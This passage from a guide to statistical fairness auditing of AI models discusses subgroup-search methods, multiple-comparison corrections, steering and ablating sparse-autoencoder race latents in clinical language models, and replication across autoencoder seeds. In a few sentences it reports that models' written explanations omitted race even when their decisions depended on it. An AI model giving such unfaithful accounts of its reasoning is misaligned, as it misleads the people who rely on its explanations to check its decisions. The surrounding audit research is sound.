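Here τ² is the variance of the true gaps across groups. An auditor can estimate it as the variance of the observed gaps minus the variance expected from sampling noise. If the average gap is zero and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 5-point gap in the worked example shrinks to about 1.8 points. With ten times as many patients, it would shrink only to about 4.3 points.

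Shrinkage improves estimates on average, but it can hide a small group that the model serves unusually badly, because it pulls small groups' estimates most strongly towards the overall mean. It also assumes that the group's true gap resembles those of the other groups. An auditor has reason to doubt this if something specific suggests a large gap, such as a device that only some patients wear. Reporting the original gap and its confidence interval beside the shrunken gap lets readers judge for themselves.

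### Methods built for searching many groups

Several research teams have developed methods that search for badly served groups and provide some protection against chance findings. Most of these methods define groups by recorded characteristics such as age and sex. An auditor could add "latent 512 is active" as another characteristic.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, which starts with groups defined by one characteristic and adds conditions only where it has not found a problem. It compares the model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, for each group with the average for everyone else. It flags a group only if the difference is statistically significant and the *effect size*, the difference in standard deviations, exceeds a chosen minimum. In one model that predicted income, the average loss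 was 0.56 for people with doctorates and 0.35 overall, and the effect size was 0.33.

Slice Finder uses *alpha-investing* to keep the expected number of false discoveries below a set fraction of the expected number of discoveries. Each test uses up part of an initial error budget and each discovery adds to it, so researchers don't need to know the number of tests beforehand.

But Slice Finder discards groups with small effect sizes before it tests the rest on the same data, and it deducts nothing from the budget for the discarded groups. In a group of 25 cases, an effect size of 0.4, the minimum in some of the experiments, gives a test statistic of about 2. Nearly every small group it tests will therefore look significant at the 0.05 level, so the guarantee is doubtful for these groups.

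Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *FairTest* by searching one part of the data and testing on another. Their program uses a decision tree to split people into groups in which an outcome depends more and more strongly on a protected attribute. It then tests those groups on the held-out data with Holm's correction, which needs to cover only the groups tested, however many splits the program tried.

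One experiment simulated an office retailer that offered discounts to customers living near a competitor's shop. Across the United States, 6% of both lower-income and higher-income customers paid the higher price. Among White Californians, 8% of lower-income customers and 4% of higher-income customers paid it. FairTest found 224 such groups, and 100 remained significant on the held-out data. It reported the 21 that showed a stronger effect than the larger groups containing them.

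*Bias Scan*, the method of Zhang and Neill, covers far more groups. If a group can include one or more values of each characteristic, four characteristics with five values each give 923,521 possible groups. The scan scores a group by how much better the data fit if the model's odds are wrong by the same factor for everyone in it. To look for the highest-scoring group, it finds the best set of values for one characteristic while holding the others fixed, then moves on to the next. It repeats this search from several random starting points.

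To test the highest score, the method simulates outcomes as if the model's predictions were correct, reruns the whole search on each simulated dataset, and compares the original top score with the simulated ones. This works like the permutation test on the largest gap. If the model's predicted risks were right for everyone, the scan would have a 5% chance of flagging anything.

The test gives stronger evidence that the model misjudges some group than that the group's exact boundaries are right. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, Zhang and Neill found that the model predicted a rate of 50% for men under 25, while the observed rate was 60% (p < 0.005). They also found that it predicted a rate of 38% for a group of 202 women whose observed rate was 21% (p = 0.035). The group consisted of women charged with minor offences whose COMPAS risk scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. There is no obvious reason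 why it should exclude women with scores of 4 or 5.

*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) adapts the method to compare part of a protected class with similar people outside it, for example Black women with women who are not Black. This is closer to testing for an interaction, but the scan finds where the racial gap is most significant without testing whether it is larger there than elsewhere. It could therefore report only women even if the gap were the same size in men. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) uses the same kind of search with a different definition of unfairness.

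*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers the broadest guarantees. It defines the gap as a group's average result minus a target, such as the average for everyone. The method repeatedly resamples the audit data, recalculates the gap for every group in a fixed collection and records the largest error, scaled for group size. It uses these errors to calculate confidence bounds that hold for all the groups at once, so an auditor can pick the most alarming group after seeing the results and still rely on its bound. The method accounts for overlap between groups, which makes it less conservative than Bonferroni.

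Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to flag groups. They prove that it controls false discoveries when groups are disjoint, and when they overlap, provided each person's result is a yes or no, such as whether the model made an error. The proof assumes that the target is known in advance, but they expect the method to work when auditors estimate the target. In the COMPAS data, they looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and flagged nearly every group of people under 25.

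These guarantees hold for large samples. In simulations with 100 to 400 cases, bounds that should have held 90% of the time held 81% to 87% of the time. An auditor with 16,384 latents and a few thousand patients should therefore check the method on shuffled data before relying on it.

| Method | What it promises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slice Finder | Limits expected false discoveries relative to expected discoveries | Screens groups by effect size on the data it tests |
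| FairTest | At most a 5% chance of any false finding | Needs enough data for both search and test |
| Bias Scan | At most a 5% chance of flagging anything if all predicted risks are right | The flagged group's boundaries may be partly chance |
| Conditional Bias Scan (Boxer and colleagues) | The same, if the protected class is treated like similar people outside it | Relies on a model of what similar people would receive |
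| Simultaneous bounds (Cherian and Candès) | 95% chance that every group's bound is correct | Less reliable in small samples |
| Flagging (Cherian and Candès) | Limits the average share of false flags | Proof requires disjoint groups or yes-or-no results |

### Tolerances and very small groups

Newer methods focus on how large a gap is and whether a group has enough members to test. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score called *significant excess*, the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the score is zero. In the worked example, the standard interval runs from about −0.1 to 10.1 points, so the 5-point gap would score zero.

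*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance that the auditor sets in advance, much like the smallest gap that matters in a frozen hypothesis. It offers one test for certifying violations, which limits false accusations, and others for screening, which accept more false alarms to miss fewer violations. Its proof that false flags are controlled across several groups covers only disjoint groups, as does the proof in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*.

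The certification test suits an audit verdict, but the case for the screening tests is weaker. Part of the screening statistic compares two random halves of the same group, which provides no information about the group's gap. In the paper's simulation settings, the more sensitive screening test flags about 12.6% of groups whose gap exactly equals the tolerance and 5% of those well below it. According to the paper's large-sample formulas, running the certification test with a 12.6% error rate would catch more violations than this screening test and flag almost no groups well below the tolerance.

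Some groups are too small for any test. Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian method when any of the four counts (people with and without the outcome, inside and outside the group) falls below 30. They also calculate the smallest group in which a disparity could be detected. If a model rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members for even a 100% rejection rate to be significant.

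Combining characteristics soon produces groups smaller than that. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) shows that only six characteristics, including ethnic background with nine categories and nationality with twelve, produce 2,592 groups. For groups with little data, the verdict depends on whether the auditor presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, as the paper's "optimist" does, or presumes the reverse, as its "pessimist" does.

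Suppose fairness requires at least 70% accuracy and a group has 50 members. By their formulas, the optimist accepts the model if it is correct for at least 30 members, while the pessimist requires at least 40. If it is correct for 30 to 39, the optimist judges the model fair and the pessimist judges it unfair from the same data.

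## Plausible explanations and tests of whether the feature causes the gap

A gap can remain statistically significant after every correction for multiple comparisons and its cause can still be unknown. Medical researchers therefore look for a biological explanation as well as a small p-value. They give much more weight to an explanation proposed before the result was known, because explanations are easy to find afterwards.

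*Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science* gives another reason to distrust late explanations in trials. Dozens of experts spend years planning a large trial, so they are unlikely to overlook an important group in which the treatment might work differently. A subgroup difference that nobody considered until the analysis is therefore probably not real. The paper applies this argument less strictly to observational research on the causes of disease, because diseases often have several causes and there may be earlier evidence that the analysts don't know about.

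Audits of model internals partly resemble that second case. Nobody has spent years thinking about what 16,000 latents do, so surprise alone isn't a reason to doubt a finding. But long searches produce many false leads, and a reader can think of a plausible explanation for most of them.

Trial investigators rarely state their explanations in advance. *High prevalence of potential biases threatens the interpretation of trials* examined 43 trials of treatments for chronic disease that reported subgroup analyses. The investigators had stated a hypothesis in advance in seven and explained the reasons for it in two. None had predicted a direction. Drugs that target a specific molecule in a tumour may be an exception. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* notes that researchers may have a clear biological hypothesis about such drugs before the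 trial starts.

### Labels that depend on the text

An auditor's explanation often begins with a latent's label, which depends on the texts someone read to write it. Ahsan and Wallace found one latent in a small language model that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, describes as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In hospital notes, it responded to heart valve replacements and tube changes. Another latent's label was about highway development, but in the notes it responded to words such as "bypass" and was related to blood flow.

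They wrote new labels by giving a larger language model the ten hospital texts that activated each latent most strongly and ten that did not activate it. The vehicle latent's new label was about medical procedures and replacements, often involving valves or other devices. The old and new labels may both describe a single feature, something like replacing a part, as it appears in two kinds of text.

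*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) had already described this problem in an older language model. In one dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron, a single unit inside the model, seemed to share a simple theme. The same neuron seemed to encode a different concept in a second dataset and yet another in a third.

An auditor should therefore write labels from the kind of text the model will handle in use and check them by hand. Even the clinical relabelling described one latent as being about patients who were Russian or spoke Russian, when it responded to ethnicity in general.

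### How often people explain a group correctly

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how well people describe groups that an algorithm has found. They trained a model to detect everyday objects in photos. They used DOMINO and a similar method, PLANESPOT, to find groups of photos in which the model often missed an object. For comparison, they made other groups by randomly picking photos in which the model missed an object.

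Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups. For each group, they described the kind of photo they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then gathered up to 40 photos that matched each description, whether or not the algorithm had put them in the group. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

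Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photos to test, and 51% of those were correct. The rate was 73% for DOMINO's groups, 49% for PLANESPOT's and 35% for random groups. Only the difference between DOMINO and random groups was statistically significant. People who saw a random handful of mistakes still found a real weakness about a third of the time, so some of DOMINO's successes would probably have occurred with random groups too.

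Participants also marked how many of the 20 photos they were shown fitted their description. Johnson and colleagues found no association between this number and whether the description was correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the two algorithms' groups. The algorithms search for photos with errors, so a group might contain 20 photos in which the model missed a distant giraffe, even if it detects most distant giraffes.

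Three people described each group. All three agreed on only 25% of the algorithms' groups, and all three gave different descriptions for 30%. Radiologists looking at X-rays might agree more than students looking at holiday photos, but an auditor working alone wouldn't find out if a colleague read the group differently.

### Changing the suspected cause

To test a suspected cause, an auditor can run a model twice on the same input and change only that cause. This is close to an experiment a cardiologist can't do, which is to replay the same heart attack without the hormone that might explain a drug's effect.

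| Test | What the auditor changes | What a change in the output shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired inputs | The race stated in a note, and nothing else | The model responds to stated race | Which features carry the response, and whether the model also responds to indirect signs of race |
| Steering | The latent's activation, which the auditor raises | The latent can move the output | Whether it does so at its ordinary strength |
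| Ablation | The latent's activation, which the auditor sets to zero or to an average value | The ordinary output depends on the latent | Whether the latent affects one group more than another |

None of these tests alone shows that a latent causes a gap between groups. To show that, the auditor has to measure the gap, remove the latent for everyone, and measure the gap again, which tests for an interaction.

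A simple change to the input can rule out a plausible explanation. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that language models screening CVs favoured Black and female candidates when the prompt included a description of Meta's company culture. The description contained phrases such as "people from all backgrounds", which seemed a likely cause. When they removed all the phrases about diversity and reran the test, the gaps remained about as large.

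### The race latent in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace applied all three tests to race, using the 2-billion and 9-billion parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. To find the latent, they took discharge summaries from adults whose records gave their race as Black or White. They recorded each latent's highest activation in each summary, then trained a probe to predict race from these activations, with a penalty that favours using few latents.

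In both models, the latent with the largest weight responded to the term "African-American". This latent alone distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, even though only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. It also responded to conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as preterm labour, and to gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. A search of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, found a latent with a similar pattern.

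#### Steering the latent

The violent associations suggested a test. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked for the patient's race and whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. They then repeated this while strengthening the latent:

new activation = old activation + α × (largest activation of any latent on that text)

The share of patients the model flagged rose by 0.51 in the smaller model and by 0.80 in the larger one. Steering with a latent for White patients changed it by −0.01 and 0.09, respectively. None of the models' written explanations for their steered answers mentioned race.

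This is strong evidence that the latent can change the answer, but the size of the change is harder to interpret. The researchers chose the strength α using 100 other accounts, based on the share of "Yes" answers divided by perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is. This favours a strength that produces many "Yes" answers without garbling the text. The increases of 0.51 and 0.80 therefore show roughly how much the latent can change the model's answers, not how much it does so on an ordinary note.

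Another difficulty is that the latent responds to police altercations as well as to Black identity. Strengthening it may make the model process the note as if the patient were Black, had been in fights, or both. It is troubling in itself that one latent combines the two, but a model could flag a patient because of the suggestion of violence without treating stated race as a risk. Paired notes that differ only in race would separate these possibilities, but the study's paired comparisons covered other questions.

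The White latent is an imperfect control. In the middle layers, where the Black latent is, the researchers could find only latents that responded to "white" in any sense, including white blood cells. They steered at later layers instead, and in the larger model they used an α of 0.9 rather than 0.06. Steering made the models describe 80% and 100% of patients as White, so it clearly affected the output. But steering at the same layer as the Black latent might have had a different effect on belligerence.

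#### Removing the latent

In the first ablation test, the models invented patients with a given condition. The table shows the share of 500 invented patients who were Black, before and after each change.

| Condition and model | Unchanged | With the latent removed | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse (smaller model) | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| Gestational hypertension (smaller model) | 85% | 52% | 71% |
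| Uterine fibroids (larger model) | 99% | 73% | 84% |

Removing one latent out of some 16,000 had a large effect here, larger than the instruction's, so the models' ordinary output on this task evidently depends on that latent. But the conditions tested already activated it strongly, so they were the most favourable cases for finding an effect.

The researchers then used tasks closer to clinical practice. They asked whether a patient was at risk of a condition, given an account of a hospital stay, or whether a patient in pain should receive medication. They ran each case twice, once with a Black patient and once with a White one. In the pain cases, they also changed the patient's name.

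They measured the difference between the model's *logits*, or raw scores, for "Yes" and "No". A gap of 0.15 would raise a patient's chance of a "Yes" from 50% to about 54%, and a gap of 0.51 would raise it to about 62%.

| Task | Model | Pairs | Gap (Black minus White) | Change in score with race latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of cocaine abuse | 2B | 437 | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Risk of gestational hypertension | 2B | 229 | 0.18 | 1.1% |
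| Risk of uterine fibroids | 9B | 223 | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 100 | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Pain medication | 9B | 100 | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant at the 0.05 level, so the models do respond to race on these tasks. For the ablation, the researchers removed every latent they had identified as related to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger, and the scores changed by less than 3%. Removing race latents in five layers at once was hardly more effective.

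Those percentages measure the change in the model's score on a case, but an auditor needs the change in the gap. Ablating the latents did slightly better on that measure. It reduced the gap by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, about a tenth and a sixth of the original gaps, but had no effect on the other three tasks. Simply telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tasks, although it overcorrected in the fifth.

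The pain results show that a plausible explanation can be weak evidence. Studies of American hospitals have found that Black patients are less likely than White patients to receive pain medication for comparable pain. A model trained on human writing might well have learned this pattern, and the larger model's gap is consistent with that. But the smaller model, from the same family, favoured Black patients by nearly as much. Someone who had tested only that model could have explained its gap just as easily, perhaps as an overcorrection from training against bias.

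Steering showed that the latent can change an output substantially, but ablation on ordinary inputs showed that it does so for invented patients and hardly at all for realistic cases. Most of the gaps in the paired cases must therefore arise through other parts of the model. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the model's representation of race may be more dispersed in complex tasks and entangled with clinical concepts.

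### Why a good predictor can have little effect

The race latent came from a search for latents that predict race, and these may not be the ones that affect the answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examined this problem in four language models, using tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition.

In one example, Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a standard search had ranked first barely changed this probability, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

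They compared two ways of predicting what an intervention will do. The first uses a probe, which records how the output varies with a latent across ordinary texts. The second uses the model's *gradient*, which gives the effect of a very small change in each activation. Multiplying the gradient by the planned change in activations and averaging over texts gives the predicted effect:

predicted effect = average of (planned change × gradient)

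When an ablation changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model. The probe did so in 17 to 35%. The probe did worse than chance partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. It read only the last word of the text, so it predicted no change for the many latents that were active only on earlier words.

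The probes also greatly overestimated effects. For latents chosen by a standard search, the gradient-based effect of steering was typically only 3 to 5% of the probe's coefficient. An auditor who ranks latents by how well they predict race or errors should therefore expect that removing many of the top ones will have little effect.

Guo and colleagues also prove, more generally, that ordinary texts show how a model behaves only for the combinations of activations those texts produce. Two models could give identical outputs on all such texts and still respond in opposite ways to an edit that creates a new combination. For the same reason, an edit far outside the usual range, such as the fortyfold edit in the mortgage study by Tripathy and Buckmann, shows little about ordinary behaviour.

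A more informative steering test would stay within the range of activations that real patients produce. Gradients are also more reliable in that range. They were a good guide when the researchers steered by up to a latent's highest observed activation, but badly wrong for most latents at five times that amount.

### When ablation misses a real cause

A latent may contribute to a gap even if removing it leaves the gap unchanged. Suppose a model rates a patient as high-risk whenever either of two latents is active, and both are active for the same patients. Removing one changes nothing, because the other is enough to produce the rating. An auditor who tested them separately would conclude that neither contributes to the gap, although removing both would close it.

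A model can also compensate when one of its parts is disabled. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) tested Chinchilla 7B, a language model, as it recalled facts. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, which moves information between words, another attention layer had a larger effect and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation in several families of models after removing *attention heads*, the smaller units that make up such a layer. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot between texts. It sometimes exceeded the original effect, so removing a component could make it seem to have the opposite of its true influence.

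Both studies concern parts of the network much larger than a single latent, so they don't show how often this happens with latents, but they do make a null result from one ablation hard to interpret. Ahsan and Wallace partly guarded against the problem by removing several latents together and repeating the test across layers. But they chose the latents by their descriptions, so a latent labelled as a clinical concept would have stayed in place even if it also carried information about race.

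Some of the relevant information may not be in any identifiable latent. Tripathy and Buckmann looked for race latents in four layers of their mortgage model, ranking latents by how much their activations differed between Black-name and White-name applications. The top ones had nothing to do with race, even though adding the average difference in activations between the two groups could reverse decisions. An audit that only removed race latents would therefore have found none to remove. The information about race may have been spread over many latents, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 latents each, may have been too small to isolate it.

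An auditor can reduce these risks by removing groups of related latents, removing a whole direction from the activations, or editing several layers at once. Each of these also removes more unrelated information, which makes it more important to check what an equally large but irrelevant edit would do.

### Comparing with irrelevant features

Almost any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its output. So if removing a race latent changes 3% of a model's answers, this means little until the auditor knows how many answers change after removing other latents. The comparison latents should be in the same layer and activate on about as many texts, with similar strength.

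To turn this into a test, the auditor can remove each of, say, 100 comparison latents in turn and measure how much the gap changes. If only two of them change it by at least as much as the race latent does, the p-value is about 0.03 (three out of 101, counting the race latent itself). The comparison also helps with reconstruction errors. An autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, so using the rebuilt activations can change the output even if the auditor removes nothing. Every comparison run will contain the same error.

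Steering should be compared with a control edit of the same size. *Invariant Atoms* (2026), a study of features in language models, builds this control from features that are inactive on a text, giving them random signs and scaling the combined edit to the same overall strength as the real one. Tripathy and Buckmann used the difference between names of the same race, which is a closer match because it controls for the effect of changing a name at all.

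A few unusual comparison features can distort the average. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compared the effects of removing chosen sets of latents from a particle physics model with the effects of removing control sets. For several of the chosen sets, the average effect of the controls was much larger than the median, because a minority of control sets contained very active latents whose removal damaged the model. An auditor who compared a race latent's effect with that average could wrongly conclude that it was not unusual. Ranking the latent's effect among those of the controls, as in the test above, avoids this problem.

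Researchers can also compare a model with a randomised version of itself, but that tests whether the analysis finds structure where there is none, not whether one feature matters more than another.

### Race in other language models

Ahsan and colleagues directly compared changing a model's internals with changing its input. They used 1,000 accounts of hospital stays by women with anxiety and asked OLMo, an open language model, whether each patient was at risk of depression. When they copied in activations for "Black" or "White" at double strength, the model flagged Black patients 8.25 percentage points more often than White patients. When they stated the patient's race in the text instead, the difference was 4.3 points.

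The internal edit may have exaggerated the model's ordinary response to race. The researchers raise another possibility, that models have implicit biases they suppress when a prompt mentions race openly. We can't tell from these numbers which explanation is right. The two results may not even really differ, because the 8.25 points are an average over four wordings of the question, with a spread of 5.8 points. For gender, the two methods gave similar results, 3.5 and 3.6 points.

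The same study tested whether race and gender affected where the correct diagnosis came in a list. It found significant differences, but used only one medical case for each comparison and sampled 500 lists. Sampling more lists makes the result for that case more precise, but doesn't show whether it holds for other patients.

#### Neurons that respond to race

In *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied individual neurons in three open models. They trained probes to recognise race, then looked for neurons whose effect on the model pointed in the same direction as the probe. Some neurons were associated with explicit terms such as "Asian", and others with indirect signs such as countries and languages.

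The researchers asked the models to guess patients' race from sentences in clinical notes that contained only indirect signs, such as a patient needing an interpreter. Llama 3.1 classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. They then forced the activations of the chosen neurons to strongly negative values and reran the cases the models had got wrong. Doing this to the explicit-term neurons corrected between 75% and 100% of the answers, depending on the model. Doing it to the neurons for indirect signs had less effect, and some of the original errors remained.

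Hu and colleagues conclude that the explicit-term neurons have more causal influence, and suggest that suppressing the indirect ones leads other parts of the network to compensate. This explanation is plausible given the work on self-repair, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it.

The intervention is also closer to steering than to ablation, because it reverses and amplifies activations instead of removing them. In Llama, the explicit-term neurons for "Asian" already had negative average activations when the model mistook White patients for Asian ones. On average, they made the wrong answer less likely, so they are unlikely to have caused it. A much stronger push in the same direction corrected most of the errors, but that shows only that the neurons can affect the answer. The models had only three races to choose from, so steering them away from "Asian" also made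 the correct answer much more likely.

#### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks come closest to showing that an internal representation causes a gap, because they measured the gap itself on ordinary inputs before and after removing the representation. They gave language models CVs that were identical except for signs of race or gender and asked whether to interview the candidate. With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the gaps were close to zero.

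Adding realistic details to the prompt brought the gaps back. When the prompt included a company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. In one model, Mistral Small, the gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 to 11 points. When a paired test finds no gap, that result may therefore hold only for the prompt tested, and this applies to the mortgage study too.

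To find the internal cause, they used a separate set of artificial texts to calculate the average difference between activations for the two races, and did the same for gender. They then edited each activation vector **v** during the hiring task:

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − b)**u**

The vector **u** is the direction of the difference, scaled to length 1, and **v** · **u** measures how far the activation lies along it. The edit sets this value to b, the midpoint between the two groups, for every candidate and leaves the other directions unchanged. The researchers applied it at every word and every layer, so that later layers could do little to restore the signal. They chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero had left some models unable to give valid answers.

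Editing four open models reduced their gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The models' average acceptance rate in the simple setting changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit did not work merely by making them reject or accept everyone. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit also worked when the only sign of race was a college. Models favoured candidates from the alumni networks of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory. These colleges differ in prestige as well as in race, so the paired CVs alone could not show which the models were responding to. The researchers' best evidence that it was race, in their view, is that the edit worked even though it was based on race in unrelated texts. Because the edit makes a large change, altering every layer, the case would be stronger if editing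 random directions in the same way did not have the same effect.

The models' own explanations would not have helped here either. The researchers examined 63 CVs for which the decision by Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, depended on the candidate's race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Other models behave differently. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) found that a small Gemma model admitted 26% more White than Black applicants to a university, and that a small Llama model hired 60% more Asian than White applicants. Nguyen and Tan identified directions that encoded race in Gemma and replaced each applicant's values along them with the average over all races. This reduced the bias by 37 to 57%, so those directions probably caused a good part of it.

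The directions did not transfer well, because changing the prompt's format could change how Gemma represented race. So an auditor who finds a race direction with one prompt and removes it when using another may see no effect even if the model still uses race.

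## Replication across training runs, randomised controls, models and hospitals

Nguyen and Tan found race directions in Gemma that worked less well when they changed the prompt's format. An auditor can learn what else a finding depends on by repeating the analysis and changing one thing at a time. Medical researchers rarely retest subgroup claims, partly because a new trial is slow and expensive. Auditors have less reason to skip retesting, because several of the repeats below need no new patients.

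| What the auditor changes | What the repeat can rule out | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's random seed | The group is an accident of one training run of the tool | Any claim about a particular latent or cluster |
| The tool | Only one kind of tool produces the group | Claims about how the model is organised inside |
| The audited model, for a null model | The same analysis would find as much in a model that has learned nothing | Claims that the model has learned to represent a group |
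| The cases | Chance, and a fit to the patients searched | Every claim about a gap |
| The hospital | Local habits in taking X-rays or writing notes | Claims about a model used at several sites |
| The audited model, for a retrained or newer one | A quirk of one trained model | Claims about models in general |

To show that a deployed model does worse on a group, an auditor needs fresh cases from wherever hospitals use it. The auditor doesn't need to test a second model, because a gap in this one harms patients whether or not other models share it. Claims about language models in general require testing more than one model, because gaps can differ between them. In the two Gemma models, for example, the gaps in pain treatment ran in opposite directions. If the vendor updates the deployed model, the auditor needs to test it again as a new model.

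A disparity does not always have to replicate with a different tool. If an auditor uses a latent to find a group, describes the group in words, and finds the same gap in new patients who fit the description, the gap is no less real even if no other autoencoder produces that latent. But if the latent itself defines the group, or the auditor reports that the model has a feature for that group, the finding has to replicate with a different tool. In the chest X-ray study, switching from CLIP to BiomedCLIP changed the groups.

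### Training the autoencoder again

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the seed matters. They used different seeds to train two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both saw the same text in the same order.

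Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the rebuilt activation. An algorithm paired the latents of the two autoencoders to maximise their average *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

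By this rule, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Two autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

A latent with a convincing label may not reappear in a second autoencoder. One latent was described as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activations well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the second autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words.

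Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in 5% or fewer).

That much better figure isn't comparable with the 30%, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model and a much smaller autoencoder. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied the stricter rule to another small model in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* and found that three runs of a standard autoencoder shared fewer than 2% of latents. An auditor therefore has to measure stability for the autoencoder in use rather than rely on a published rate.

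### Unstable latents in a reproducible subspace

When a latent does not reappear, the second autoencoder may have missed that part of the model's activations or may have divided the same part differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. Unstable latents effectively spread over 59% to 65% of the dimensions in the activations, compared with 80% to 81% for stable ones. The subspace (the set of dimensions) that best described the unstable latents in one run also described those in other runs well.

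They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which they knew the true features. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and autoencoders recovered these almost every time. Another 20 lay in one plane, and the latents for these reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. An autoencoder can describe a plane equally well with many different sets of directions, so which set it learns depends on the seed. The researchers note that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model arises the same way.

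The subspace is also large. GPT-2's standard version has 768 dimensions, so the unstable latents still spread over about 450 to 500 of them. We learn little about any particular group of patients from knowing that an unstable latent lies somewhere in that subspace.

When a group is defined by one latent, its membership may depend on the autoencoder's training seed. One autoencoder might learn a latent that combines Black identity with violence, like the one Ahsan and Wallace found, while another learns a separate latent for each. Thresholding these latents would select different patients and could give different gaps, even though the audited model hadn't changed.

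Matched latents can also flag different patients. If the activations of two latents are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, only about 39% of the patients in the top 5% on one latent would also be in the top 5% on the other. Auditors should compare the patients flagged by each latent as well as the latents' directions. If the overlap is poor, a written description of the group is a safer definition than any one latent.

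Instability may affect small patient groups most. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of words on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and a latent for a rare kind of patient will also be active rarely. Most unstable latents may be of little interest to an auditor, though. Their descriptions were more often about word fragments, and removing them harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents.

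### Running the analysis on a random model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons, it found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

The paper gives a similar example for BERT, an older language model, with every weight set at random. The researchers passed 300 sentences from film reviews through this untrained model and averaged the activations for each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, although the researchers expect that none would remain significant after a correction for multiple tests.

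A correction wouldn't remove their other result, that a probe trained on the random model's activations predicted whether a review was positive better than guessing. Random layers scramble the words without erasing them, so "wonderful" and "terrible" still produce different activations. The probe can therefore detect a real difference in the text even though the model has learned nothing.

The remedy is to compare the trained model with many null models. If B is the number of null models, the p-value is

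p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

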